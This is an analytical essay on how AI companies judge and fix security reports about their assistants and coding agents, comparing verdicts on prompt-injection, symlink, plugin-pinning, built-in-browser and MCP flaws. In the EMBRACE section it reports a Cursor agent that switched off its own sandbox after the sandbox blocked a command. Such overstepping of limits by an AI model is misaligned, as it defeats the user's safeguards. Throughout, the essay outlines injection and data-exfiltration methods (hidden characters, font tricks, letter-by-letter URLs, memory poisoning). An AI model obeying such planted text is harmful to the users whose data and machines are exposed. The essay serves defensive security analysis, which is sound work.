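Thacker gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. A stranger's message can make it leak the summary by displaying an image from the stranger's website, sending an email, or fetching a web page. The injection is almost the same each time, but each route needs a different fix. The developer can block images from unknown sites, ask the user before sending mail, and let the assistant fetch only addresses the user has supplied. Thacker complains that some companies see "prompt injection" in several such reports and close all but one as duplicates. If a company then fixes only the route in the report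 it kept, the other two routes stay open.

By Thacker's standard, the coding error Koi reported in the extensions is a real flaw. Russell's leaked system prompt probably isn't one, unless it held something sensitive. LayerX's report does describe a flaw, which is awkward for Anthropic. Claude can run a command because of instructions in a calendar entry, and an obvious fix is to ask the user first. The debate hardly affects Adversa's report, because the malicious server starts before the model has read anything.

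Calling prompt injection a weakness gives developers a reason to close reports that show only that a model obeyed some odd text. But it also weakens their reply that prompt injection can't be fixed, since they can often fix what the injection leads to.

Thacker allows some exceptions. Suppose a company uses an AI to read security logs and raise the alarm, and an attacker writes text into the logs that makes it ignore a break-in. The developer can't add a confirmation step because the AI takes no action. The harm is the wrong judgement, and having a person check every log would defeat the purpose of the product.

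Måløy's work on Word looks like another exception. He hid instructions in a document, and when Copilot used that document as a source for a new report, it halved the financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the report, which could then infect other documents. Asking the user to confirm before Copilot writes the report would do little good, because the user had requested it. In cases like this, it makes sense to call the injection itself the vulnerability.

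### The case for declining

Developers have a strong argument based on user choice. An agent that can't read a calendar or run a command isn't much use, people connect these tools on purpose, and a company can't guarantee the safety of every program a customer decides to run. Anthropic asks users to be as careful with MCP servers as with any third-party software. Its Claude Code documentation also says that Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria but doesn't check the security of any MCP server.

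They can also argue that fixing one injection achieves little because there are endlessly many others. Måløy's experience with the Word attack supports this. He reported it in March 2026, and in early April Microsoft released a change that stopped his original wording, but a reworded version got through. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, and by the next day Måløy had found a way past that too. Blocking one wording barely changes s₁, the success rate in the formula for added risk, if an attacker can find another in a day.

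This is a good reason to close a report that contains only a new wording, but a poor reason to decline LayerX's report or Adversa's. A confirmation prompt before Claude runs a command would apply to every calendar entry, however the attacker worded it, and Adversa's attack doesn't depend on persuading the model.

Staff time is also limited. Mynavi News observes that even Microsoft can't respond to every issue researchers point out. Google had to stop accepting some reports in October 2026 because so many were invalid. A rule such as "the user agreed to this" lets staff close a report in minutes, but deciding so fast can lead to mistakes. Tenable got its first answer in a day, and it was wrong. Tenable knew enough to object, but a less experienced researcher might have given up.

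More warnings would also have a drawback, because people who see a prompt for every action soon approve them all without reading. Anthropic lists measures against "prompt fatigue" among Claude Code's protections. Interactive terminal sessions now start by default in a mode where a separate model, rather than the user, reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. That may well be safer than asking a tired user. But if Anthropic's own model approves a harmful action that the user never saw, it is much harder to argue that the user agreed to it.

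### What a trust prompt transfers

A "yes" to Claude Code's trust dialog could mean "I accept whatever this project does to my computer" or "I think these files are harmless". Anthropic's position depends on something like the first meaning. Adversa argues that a reasonable user means something closer to the second, and that a user who thinks only about the code inside a folder hasn't agreed to let a program read passwords stored elsewhere.

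Anthropic's best reply would be a hatchway argument. Developers who trust a malicious project will usually build or test it, which runs its code with the same privileges as the server, so starting the server automatically adds almost no risk for them. But other people open an unfamiliar project in Claude Code to find out what it does before they run it. Without the flaw, none of the project's code would run at that stage, so the flaw adds all of the harm.

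Suppose 1,000 developers open malicious projects in a year. 700 would have run the code anyway, and 300 only want to read it. With the old dialog, 200 of the 300 refuse or leave the servers off. With the new one, only 50 refuse.

| | Old dialog | New dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Would have run the code anyway | 700 | 700 |
| Wanted only to read it and refuse or leave the servers off | 200 | 50 |
| Wanted only to read it and let the servers start | 100 | 250 |
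| Victims added by the automatic start | 100 | 250 |

On these invented numbers, the change of wording adds 150 victims, all of whom pressed "yes", so their consent doesn't show that the added risk is small. The size of that risk depends on how many people only want to read the code and how many of them understand the dialog. Adversa believes most users install a tool, run it and accept the defaults, which is plausible, but it gives no figures. Anthropic could test how well developers understand the two dialogs by showing them both and asking what they think will happen next.

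A clearer dialog is possible. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Google's command-line agent lists a project's servers by name before it starts them. But trust is still the default, so a user who presses Enter without reading still starts them. For people in a hurry, the default probably matters more than the wording.

### Whether a combination counts

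In LayerX's attack, the victim has approved a calendar tool and a tool that runs commands. Anthropic treats these as two choices the user has already made. LayerX thinks sending text from one to the other needs its own approval, at least once, because nobody who connects a calendar expects that an invitation could run code.

Neither permission is unusual, and few users would think about the two together. The email assistant that could read private files and open web addresses had a similar problem. Willison named this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft 365 Copilot has the first two by default, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, so a leak depends on whether an attacker can find a way to send the data out.

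Adding a tool can also make an existing flaw much worse. The security company Varonis found flaws in Copilot that exposed only what victims had shared with it during their sessions, unless they had connected other accounts. If a victim had connected Gmail and Google Drive, the attacker could also get passwords from emails and the contents of stored files, as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports. The attack is the same, but the loss from each successful attack, L₁, is far larger.

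Anthropic could label each extension by whether it brings in text from outsiders and whether it can do serious damage, without examining every pair of extensions. Once a session had read outside text, Claude Desktop could require approval before using a dangerous tool. The software around the model would only need to track which tools the model had used, and the model wouldn't need to recognise a hostile instruction.

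LayerX is probably right that nobody needs calendar entries to trigger commands without approval, but many useful tasks combine the same kinds of tools. A programmer may want Claude to read customers' bug reports and run the failing tests all day, and a general rule requiring approval would constantly interrupt that work. Anthropic could reduce the interruptions by letting users exempt particular pairs of tools, and users would then at least have thought about the pairs they exempted.

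### Who sets the baseline

Anthropic judges LayerX's attack by what it adds to Claude's abilities. The user has already given Claude the power to run commands, so by this measure the attack adds little. LayerX looks instead at what the attacker gains, because a stranger who could previously only send the user a calendar invitation can now run code on the user's computer.

LayerX has the right starting point for calculating added risk, because the attacker is the stranger. By that measure the flaw adds risk even though every part of it was known and permitted, but nobody has enough data to say how much. Anthropic could still decline to fix it because users are better placed to manage the danger, but that would be a judgement about responsibility rather than about risk. Anthropic never said that the attack adds no risk, only that it is "outside our current threat model", which means that the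 company hasn't promised to prevent it.

Paz wants the industry to agree on a "shared responsibility" model that defines who must secure each part of an AI tool. Anthropic has already said a good deal in its replies about what it expects of users, but it has been less clear about who should watch for dangerous combinations, which was the subject of LayerX's dispute.

Money may influence both sides' choice of baseline. LayerX, Koi, Adversa and Tenable all sell security products or services, and a score of 10 or a memorable name for a flaw gets attention. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many are overhyped, but still calls it sobering that the security company Zenity showed an email could make a Copilot agent send customer data to an attacker. Independent researchers have a financial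 stake too. Thacker says companies' habit of merging prompt-injection reports has cost him and his friends bounty money.

Developers sell agents partly on how much they can do without asking the user, so every added warning makes the product a little less attractive. Accepting a report can also mean paying a bounty, taking engineers off other work and publicly disclosing a flaw in the company's own product. These incentives encourage developers to assume that users have already agreed to a lot, which makes a newly found flaw appear to add less risk.

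A finding can be true even if the researcher has a commercial motive, and Anthropic confirmed what Koi and Tenable had found. Severity ratings are more open to bias because the people who score a flaw often have an interest in the result. Paz scored LayerX's discovery himself, and Anthropic decided how severe Tenable's was. The public database entry for the flaw Tenable found includes a score of 5.3 from GitHub, but the US standards institute that runs the database hasn't added its own assessment.

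## Do developers reach the same verdict on the same flaw?

Comparing developers' verdicts on the same flaw is one way to check for bias. Researchers often find the same flaw in several AI products and report it to all the developers. If one developer fixes the flaw and another calls it out of scope, either the products differ in a way that matters or at least one developer has judged badly.

Some differences between products justify different verdicts. A coding agent that asks before changing a file lets an attacker do less than one that changes the file before asking. An agent that updates its plugins in the background exposes people who would have been safe with manual updates. If a page in a project can read the whole disk, the company has broken its word only if it promised to keep the project separate from the rest of the disk. But when two products match on all these points, opposite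 verdicts are hard to defend.

### Attacks that rely on fooling someone

In 2025 the security company FireTail tested how chatbots handle characters that a model reads but a screen doesn't display. An attacker can use these characters to hide instructions in an email or calendar invitation that looks normal to the recipient. Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were susceptible, while ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot were not. Google declined to act because the attack could only result in social engineering, meaning deceiving a person rather than breaking software.

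LayerX, which also wrote the calendar report about Claude, tested a related trick in December 2025. A web page can load a font that draws some letters as others, so a visitor sees different text from what an assistant reads in the page's code. If the page shows a harmful instruction and the visitor asks the assistant whether it is safe, the assistant will read something harmless and approve it. Microsoft accepted the report, but the other developers called it out of scope, including Google, which had at first given it a high priority.

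| Report | Developer | Verdict | Stated reason | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden characters, 2025 | Google | Declined | Only results in social engineering | None at publication |
| Font rendering, December 2025 | Microsoft | Accepted | None published | Fixed, according to LayerX |
| Font rendering, December 2025 | Google | Accepted, then closed | Relies too much on social engineering | None reported |
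| Font rendering, December 2025 | Other developers | Out of scope | Mostly social engineering | None reported |

The reason Google gave is true of the font trick, but it doesn't show that the added risk is small. Suppose 1,000 people visit a page that tells them to run a harmful command. Fifty run it at once, and another 100 ask their assistant first. Without the trick, the assistant talks 90 of those 100 out of it, so the page has 60 victims. With the trick, 80 of the 100 run the command, so the page has 130 victims, and the 70 extra are all people who checked with their assistant first.

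For hidden characters, whether the developer's reason holds depends on what the assistant can do. If Gemini only summarises an invitation, the attacker has to get the user to believe the summary and act on it. If Gemini can also send mail, the hidden text might cause harm without fooling anyone. So a verdict that was reasonable for a chatbot can become wrong after the developer adds a tool, even though the flaw hasn't changed.

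Some chatbots passed FireTail's test, which shows that developers can do something about hidden characters, and Google didn't claim otherwise. The developers of the chatbots that passed had no flaw to judge, so this case compares products more than verdicts.

### An old trick with file links

GhostApproval, which the security company Wiz published in July 2026, allows a closer comparison because all the products are coding assistants. It uses symbolic links, files that only point to another file and have existed on Unix systems for decades. A malicious project includes a link with a harmless name that points to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. When the agent tries to edit the harmless-looking file, it changes the sensitive one instead, which can give the attacker control of the machine.

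Wiz reported the problem to six developers. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it high or critical and fixed it, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*. ITPro also says there is no evidence that anyone has exploited it. The table covers five of the six products.

| Product | When the file changes | Verdict | Stated reason | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
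| Amazon Q Developer | Before the user can object | Accepted | – | Language server 1.69.0 |
| Cursor | After the user accepts | Accepted | – | Version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | After the user accepts | Accepted | – | Fixed |
| Claude Code | After the user accepts | Declined | User trusted the folder and approved the edit | Versions from 2.1.173 follow the link to the real file |
| Windsurf | Before the user can object | None reported | – | None reported |

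Anthropic had a fair reason to treat Claude Code's flaw as milder than the ones in Amazon's tool and Windsurf. Those two tools wrote to the disk before offering to undo the change, so an attacker could compromise a machine without the user approving anything. In Windsurf, the attacker's key was already in place when the accept and reject buttons appeared.

That doesn't explain why Anthropic disagreed with Google and Cursor. Their products also asked the user first, and also showed the name of the link instead of the file it led to. Claude Code was arguably worse in one respect, because its prompt asked only about an edit to "project settings.json" even though Wiz found that the model's reasoning had correctly identified "a symbolic link to the Claude settings file".

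Anthropic's reason relies on the user having consented twice, by trusting the folder and by approving the edit, but neither quite covers the attack. Trusting a folder means trusting what is inside it, and this link led outside. Approving an edit to one file isn't approval to edit another. The hatchway argument, that users who trust a project will usually run its code anyway, would have been a better reply. But it applies equally to Cursor and Antigravity, whose developers still rated the flaw high or critical.

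The developers' verdicts differed more than the changes to their products did. Anthropic added a warning around the time Wiz published, and Claude Code now works out where such links lead. ITPro doesn't establish whether the report prompted these changes.

### A protection that failed

In the cases so far, a developer could argue that the user had made a mistake or accepted a risk. That argument is much weaker for Plugin4Shell, a flaw that the security company AIR found in May 2026, reported in June and published in September.

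Plugins add abilities to a coding agent. After reviewing a plugin, a marketplace can "pin" it by recording the identifier of the exact version it checked. Users should then keep getting that version, even if the plugin's owner changes the code, until the marketplace approves another. AIR found that four agents requested the pinned version without checking that they had received it. An attacker who controlled a plugin's source could therefore substitute other code while the pin still looked intact, as Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains.

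| Product | Response | Stated reason | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed | – | Version 2.1.179 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Fixed | – | Version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | Not fixed | None reported | None at publication |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Not fixed | Google is retiring the product | Users told to move to Antigravity |

The baseline is easier to find here than in most cases. Without the flaw, someone who took over a popular plugin could still change it, but people with the pinned version would be safe unless the reviewers later approved the malicious code. With the flaw, the same takeover would put them at risk. They installed a reviewed plugin from a marketplace they trusted, so it would be strange to say they had agreed to run something else.

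AIR has some evidence that takeovers happen on a large scale. In separate research, it counted 925 hijacked "skills", add-ons for agents, which had reached 134,000 agents. A plugin that AIR built spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was withdrawn. But neither figure measures how many agents are exposed to Plugin4Shell. The version of the attack that affects Claude Code, Codex and Copilot depends on a naming trick that Bitbucket and privately run servers allow but GitHub, the largest code host, forbids. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* relayed researchers' warnings of an immediate risk to businesses. Those warnings may be right for a firm that hosts its own plugins but too strong for one that gets them all from GitHub.

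This gives Microsoft, which owns GitHub, a possible defence. If nearly all Copilot's plugins are hosted on GitHub, few users are exposed. Update defaults may also matter. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background, so the malicious code can arrive without the user doing anything. If Copilot waits for the user to update, the attack is slower and reaches fewer people. Both would be legitimate reasons to give the flaw a lower priority, but nobody can check them until Microsoft states them and provides numbers. The limit on GitHub-hosted plugins also applies to Claude Code and Codex, and their developers still fixed the flaw.

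Google's response is harder to classify. Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system that the attack defeats, so the flaw can't exist there, but it also lacks the protection that pinning was supposed to provide. Anyone who stays on Gemini CLI remains exposed. AIR has a commercial interest here because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and it says neither was affected.

Anthropic's two verdicts are consistent if the company asks whether the user approved the action. In GhostApproval the user had clicked something, while in Plugin4Shell the user might not have been present. The age of the technique doesn't seem to have mattered in either case. Three developers treated GhostApproval as serious even though file links are decades old.

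### Browsers inside coding assistants

Many coding assistants now include a small browser, which the agent uses to preview a web page it has built or read documentation. In October 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published a study of these browsers in five products. An ordinary browser follows three rules: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Forever found that each of the five built-in browsers broke one of these rules, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*.

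| Product | What a page or file could do | Verdict | Stated reason | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a command after one key press | No reply to report of 10 September | – | 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address | None needed, since GitHub fixed it before Forever reported it | – | 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | Read files across the disk | Declined report of 23 July | User trusted the folder | 17 August, after reports from another company |
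| VS Code (Microsoft) | Read files across the disk | Declined report of 10 September | User trusted the folder | None by 29 October |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Read files across the disk | No reply to report of 27 July | – | None by 29 October |

Although Forever named them all EMBRACE, these are at least three different faults. In Cursor, a web page could show the agent a hidden command. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack didn't work every time and depended on the model. In Copilot, a false address appeared above a fake login form. According to Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026), that flaw was confirmed on 26 September and fixed on 13 October. We can't learn much from either fault about how developers judge file theft.

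The other three products do make a useful comparison. In Forever's scenario, a developer downloads a project that looks like a dull financial report and asks the assistant to set it up. The assistant follows the project's instructions and offers a link to a file. One click opens a page that can collect passwords and keys from anywhere on the disk.

Codex had no rule confining such a page to the project's folder. VS Code and Claude Desktop did, but their rule didn't cover background scripts that the page could start. The harm was the same in all three. Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports even though the flaw bypassed a protection they had built, which suggests that verdicts did not depend on whether a developer had broken a promise. OpenAI never answered Forever, but it told The Register that it knew of the problem and was working on a solution, according to *Eingebaute Browser in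 KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Microsoft and Anthropic both pointed to the prompt that asks whether the user trusts a folder. Weizman replied that everyone accepts the prompt because the assistant is unusable otherwise, so it "provides zero protection to the user". That claim is too strong, because a suspicious user can still refuse, and Weizman gives no figures. A better objection is that the folder rule confines a project's pages to the project, which would be pointless if trusting the project meant letting them read the whole disk. Microsoft could answer that the rule is only an extra layer, but then it should be able to explain what the rule is for.

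The hatchway argument supports Microsoft's position too, because setting up a stranger's project usually means running its code. But the argument doesn't apply to people who only wanted to look at the report.

### Forever's report and Noma's

Forever also says that Anthropic declined its report of 23 July and then accepted one from another company, Noma Security, on 24 July. Cornelißen describes the two reports as equivalent, and if they were, Anthropic reversed itself within a day.

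Noma's own chronology is different. It reported a flaw it calls SneakPeek on 4 July, and Anthropic released a first fix on 24 July, according to Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek*. Noma then found a way around that fix, and Anthropic released the final one on 17 August. Blanco (2026), in *SneakPeek*, gives the same dates for the first report and the final fix.

Forever's account gives 24 July as the date of a report, while Noma's gives it as the date of a fix. Most likely, Noma tested the fix as soon as it came out, saw that it failed and reported this the same day, though neither company has confirmed this. If so, the researcher was showing Anthropic's staff on 24 July that their fix was incomplete. The staff had accepted the case earlier that month and already believed the researcher, so they weren't judging a new claim.

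The attacks themselves were close but not identical.

| | Forever | Noma |
|---|---|---|
| First reported | 23 July | 4 July |
| Disguise | A financial report | A report on test coverage |
| What the user asks for | Setting up the project | Reviewing or editing the report |
| How the page opens | The user clicks a link | Claude's preview pane opens it automatically |
| How it gets at other files | A background script that the folder rule doesn't cover | First, a large file that the pane handled with weaker protections; after the fix, a background script |
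| What it can steal | Keys, tokens and private files | Keys, tokens and cloud credentials |
| Anthropic's verdict | Declined | Accepted and rated 8.7 |

Two of these differences could justify rating Noma's flaw higher. It needed no click, and its victim had asked Claude only to read or edit a document, whereas Forever's victim had asked for a stranger's project to be set up. By the hatchway argument, Noma's flaw therefore added more risk.

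But Anthropic cited the user's trust in the folder, not the click or the setup, when it declined Forever's report, and that reason fits Noma's case just as well. Noma's victim had also opened a stranger's project in Claude, and Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* says that the attack ran without a *new* permission prompt. Anthropic should have declined both reports if trusting a folder covers whatever its pages do, and it needed another reason to decline Forever's if it doesn't.

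By 23 July Anthropic had known about Noma's flaw for almost three weeks, so its staff could have told Forever that they were already repairing the preview pane and would check whether the repair covered the route Forever had reported. Checking might have been useful, because Forever's published account describes the same kind of background script that Noma used to get around the first fix. If the July report described it too, Anthropic had a description of the bypass one day before it released the fix.

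Different people may have handled the two reports, or Forever's may have been harder to follow. Anthropic didn't answer The Register's questions, and neither company's report is public in the form Anthropic received. The claim that Anthropic gave opposite verdicts on identical reports a day apart is probably wrong. Anthropic was still inconsistent in a narrower sense, because it rejected one report for a reason that would also have ruled out another it had already accepted.

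In a second comparison, VS Code had the same incomplete folder rule as Claude Desktop, and Microsoft gave the same reason for declining. Anthropic eventually closed the background-script route because Noma had found it too. Microsoft's users were still waiting for a fix at the end of October. Cornelißen checked the release notes for the 28 October version of VS Code and found none. Anthropic's final fix probably also protects against Forever's attack, though neither Forever nor Anthropic has said so.

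### Whether any developer is simply stricter

No developer here is consistently strict or lenient. Anthropic declined GhostApproval and Forever's report but accepted Noma's and fixed Plugin4Shell. Microsoft was the only developer to accept the font trick, but it declined the report on VS Code. Google declined two attacks because they relied on deceiving people, then fixed GhostApproval, which also relies on deceiving people.

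Google's verdicts can be reconciled. In GhostApproval, the misleading words were in Antigravity's own dialog, whereas in the font trick the misleading content was on an outsider's page. A company is more clearly responsible for what its own product shows users about an action they are about to approve. But this distinction is weaker than it first appears, because in the font trick the user also relies on the assistant's answer, and the assistant is the developer's product.

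Microsoft's verdicts are harder to reconcile, perhaps because the company has several products with separate teams and separate promises to users. In VS Code, an editor, trusting a folder has long had a specific meaning. An assistant that tells a user a dangerous page is safe fails at the one thing the user asked it to do. That could explain a stricter view of the font trick, but it doesn't explain the gap in VS Code's folder rule.

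Developers don't always accept reports of flaws that defeat protections they built. Only two of the four developers fixed Plugin4Shell, and in the folder rule case, Microsoft and Anthropic both declined a report that showed how to get around their own barrier. Developers seem to give more weight to a protection they have advertised to users, such as pinning, than to one that works unseen in the background.

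### Who chose the cases

These five cases may overstate how often developers disagree, because researchers picked them, and a disagreement between famous companies makes a better story than a flaw that everyone quietly fixed. Suppose researchers report each of 100 flaws to several developers, and the developers agree about 90 of them. If the researchers publicise half of the disagreements but only a tenth of the agreements, readers hear of five disagreements and nine agreements. Developers would then appear to disagree 36% of the time rather than 10%.

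The researchers also supply most of the facts. All five companies sell security products or services, and Forever sells monitoring for AI agents. The public usually learns a developer's reasons from a sentence or two in a researcher's post, and several developers gave no reasons. Cursor never replied to Forever but fixed the flaw within three weeks, so a developer's silence doesn't necessarily mean it has refused to act.

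A fairer test would use a random sample of old reports rather than ones chosen by researchers. Several developers could remove the names from these reports and have staff at each company judge them against a description of the same product. Each company could first give the reports to two of its own triage staff separately and measure how often they agree. Piao and colleagues published this figure for the two readers who sorted reporting policies in their study. For triage staff, it would show how much a verdict like the one on Forever's report depends on who reads it.

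## How does the verdict affect what gets fixed?

A developer's verdict on a report doesn't determine what gets fixed. Cursor fixed the flaw in its built-in browser without answering Forever, and Anthropic declined the GhostApproval report but now has Claude Code follow file links to the real file. Even when a developer accepts a report, its repair can leave much of the problem in place.

The table lists six possible outcomes, using the hypothetical email assistant that pays a stranger's invoice.

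| Outcome | What the company does | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for the instance | Blocks the trick the researcher used | Attackers would need a long time to find a substitute |
| Fix for the class | Asks the user before every payment | Many attacks lead to the same harmful action |
| Partial fix | Asks only about payments over $100 | It prevents most of the loss quickly, and staff keep working on the rest |
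| Documentation change | Warns users about connecting a bank account | Users want the risky feature and can avoid the danger once they know about it |
| Fix left to others | Tells firms that build on the assistant to add their own check | Those firms control the part that fails and know how to secure it |
| No fix | Leaves the product alone | The added risk is close to zero, or any repair would cost users more than the flaw does |

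The reason a developer gives for its verdict makes some of these outcomes more likely. If staff decide a behaviour is by design, engineers have no error to correct, so a researcher can usually expect a warning in the documentation at most. If staff decide a problem is already known, they may delay fixing it until they can deal with the whole class of problems.

### A data theft that came back

In September 2025 the security company Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent send a user's private data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer couldn't detect the leak on the company network.

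OpenAI's protection targeted how the data got out. A website's owner can see which addresses visitors request, so an attacker can read private data that ChatGPT includes in a request to the attacker's site. ChatGPT now refuses to add information to an address before opening it, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026).

Radware found a way around this and named it ZombieAgent. The attacker supplied ready-made web addresses, each standing for one letter or digit, and ChatGPT leaked the data by opening them in the right order. This didn't break the rule, because ChatGPT never changed an address. The repair had not fixed the underlying problem, which was that ChatGPT could read private mail, follow a stranger's instructions and open the stranger's links. Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026) describes AI vendors' protections in general as "largely rule-based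 and reactive", though Radware is developing a product to protect agents.

The first repair probably helped, because leaking one character per request is slow. A 12-character password takes 12 requests, while a 3,000-character email takes 3,000, which OpenAI would be more likely to notice. But passwords and access codes, which criminals want most, are short.

ZombieAgent got past a second protection, which normally stops ChatGPT from using its memory (stored facts about the user) in a chat connected to outside services such as Gmail. According to SecurityWeek, a malicious file could plant a rule in that memory that made ChatGPT consult it and carry out the attacker's instructions before answering each message. The attacker could then keep stealing data in later conversations, which could do more damage than a single leak.

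Radware reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, the same month it announced ShadowLeak. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December but didn't explain how, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, so outsiders can't judge whether the flaw will return. A ban on leaking data one character at a time would again fix only one instance of the problem, and a researcher might get around it too. Thacker's remedy for email assistants, letting them open only web addresses the user has supplied, would stop both attacks.

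### Eight releases of a browser extension

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser, including on websites where the user is logged in. In early 2026, Anthropic patched a flaw that let any website send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. Koi, which found the flaw, said the extension had over 3 million users.

On 27 April LayerX reported a related flaw, later called ClaudeBleed. Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai without checking who had put it there. Other browser extensions can run scripts on web pages, so a malicious extension could make Claude share a private file from Google Drive or send email in the user's name.

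Anthropic replied the next day that the report was a duplicate and that engineers had already prepared a fix to remove the faulty code. But version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept the code and added an approval step in Claude's side panel, where a malicious extension couldn't click it. LayerX found that the step did nothing for users who had chosen the "Act without asking" mode. It also found a way to open a side panel that behaved as if that mode were on when the user hadn't chosen it.

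In May, Anthropic also stopped outside scripts from sending Claude arbitrary text. The scripts could then only start one of nine fixed tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. This removed a lot of risk, because an attacker could no longer tell Claude to share a particular file with a stranger.

On 21 May another security company, Manifold Security, reported two remaining problems in version 1.0.72. The Hacker News (2026) describes both:

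- **The forged click.** Claude starts one of the nine tasks when the user clicks a button on claude.ai. The extension didn't check whether a person or a script had clicked. Manifold scored this flaw 7.7 if Claude asks before acting and 9.6 if it doesn't.
- **The skipped permissions.** A setting in the side panel's address can turn off all permission checks. No outsider could change that address at the time, but a future bug might make it possible.

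Anthropic closed both reports. It said the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the other report as informative because only the extension sets the address, for tasks the user has already told Claude to run unattended.

Anthropic had marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June, but on 7 July Manifold found the relevant code identical in version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it had reported on. The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed this. The researcher, Ax Sharma, thought one extra line of code would block the forged clicks, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) sums up the researchers' complaint that the list of tasks limited what an extension could ask for, "but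 not who could ask it".

Anthropic's reason for merging the first report was sound in May, because the forged click and ClaudeBleed have the same cause and one good repair would fix both. It no longer held once staff marked the broader report as resolved, because the forged click still worked and its own report was already closed. Anthropic may have decided that the remaining risk was too small to matter, but it hadn't said so publicly by 14 July.

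Such a decision might have been defensible. A malicious extension that can read every website can already read a victim's Gmail when the page is open, so the flaw adds little for that attacker. It adds more for an extension with access only to claude.ai. Even then, the attacker can't write Claude's instructions, and LayerX had found that scripts on the page can't see into the side panel. So starting the Gmail task doesn't by itself give the attacker the mail, and Manifold's score of 9.6 may be too high.

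The second closure relied on the argument that only someone who already had access could use the setting. That was true of version 1.0.80. But in version 1.0.70, LayerX had opened a side panel without the approval step, so a bug that exposes the setting is a realistic possibility.

The Hacker News found no patch, CVE or advisory as of 14 July, but that doesn't settle whether a release after 1.0.80 fixed the forged click. Borah (2026) wrote in September, in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, that two rounds of patches that year had brought "no reduction in exposure". Borah was criticizing how much authority the agent has, which patches don't change.

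### Who should make MCP safe

Anthropic could have fixed its own extension at any time. The dispute over MCP was about whether Anthropic or thousands of other developers should make a fix.

MCP servers often run on the same machine as the AI product that uses them. The product starts the server by running a command stored in its settings, and the two programs then exchange text through a channel called stdio. Anyone who can write that settings entry can therefore run any command on the machine. In 2026, OX Security found products that let strangers do this. One of them, GPT Researcher, let users type in the command, and the machine ran it even when no MCP server started.

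OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* blames Anthropic's official software kits, which developers use to build MCP products, for not restricting the command. OX estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable, and it ran commands on six companies' live services. When OX asked Anthropic to change the kits, Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected", as did LangChain, whose software connects many products to MCP.

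ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic's reason, which is that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". This applies to most coding assistants, which ask the user before changing the settings file, but not to a public web form where the attacker types in the command and nobody else is asked for permission.

Anthropic could have made a better argument. This part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is meant to start programs, and every major programming language has a function that runs commands. If a website passes a stranger's text to that function, the website's developer has made the mistake. Similarly, according to a summary of the MCP project's security policy, a malicious server can run any code once somebody starts it, and anyone who wants it isolated must arrange that themselves. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply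 chains' advisory*, also thinks OX's finding is narrower than its headline suggests.

OX replied that tens of thousands of developers can't all be expected to find and avoid the same problem. The results in its report support this. Of the ten products with CVEs, three had a patch, one had added a warning, and OX listed the other six only as "reported".

OX Security's proposed fixes varied in quality. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, OX wanted the kits to accept only servers described in a prepared file, allow only certain commands, and make developers deliberately switch on anything riskier. It also wanted marketplaces to verify who wrote each server. But OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* shows that two products, Upsonic and Flowise, already allowed only certain commands, and that OX got around both lists because some of the permitted programs can start other programs.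 A simple list in the official kits would probably have failed in the same way. Requiring developers to switch on riskier options looks more useful, since they would notice the danger but could still use the feature if they needed it.

After the dispute, Anthropic changed its security policy to advise caution with stdio and say that developers are responsible for securing their code. The Model Context Protocol project's guidance requires products with one-click setup to show users the exact command and get their approval, and recommends running the server in a sandbox. This advice only helps users whose developers follow it. Forkast reports that two US security agencies, in guidance from 2026, treat the way MCP starts local programs as a structural risk.

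Anthropic does fix flaws in MCP software it wrote itself. For example, the company Cyata reported three flaws in Anthropic's server for the code-management system Git in June 2025, and Anthropic fixed them that December, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*. Until then, an attacker could run code by combining that server with one that handles files.

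### How the downstream repairs have gone

Alt Security, another security company, examined a range of software built around MCP and published its findings in November 2026. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that developers had fixed the five flaws Alt made public, but that many of the dozens it reported privately were still unfixed.

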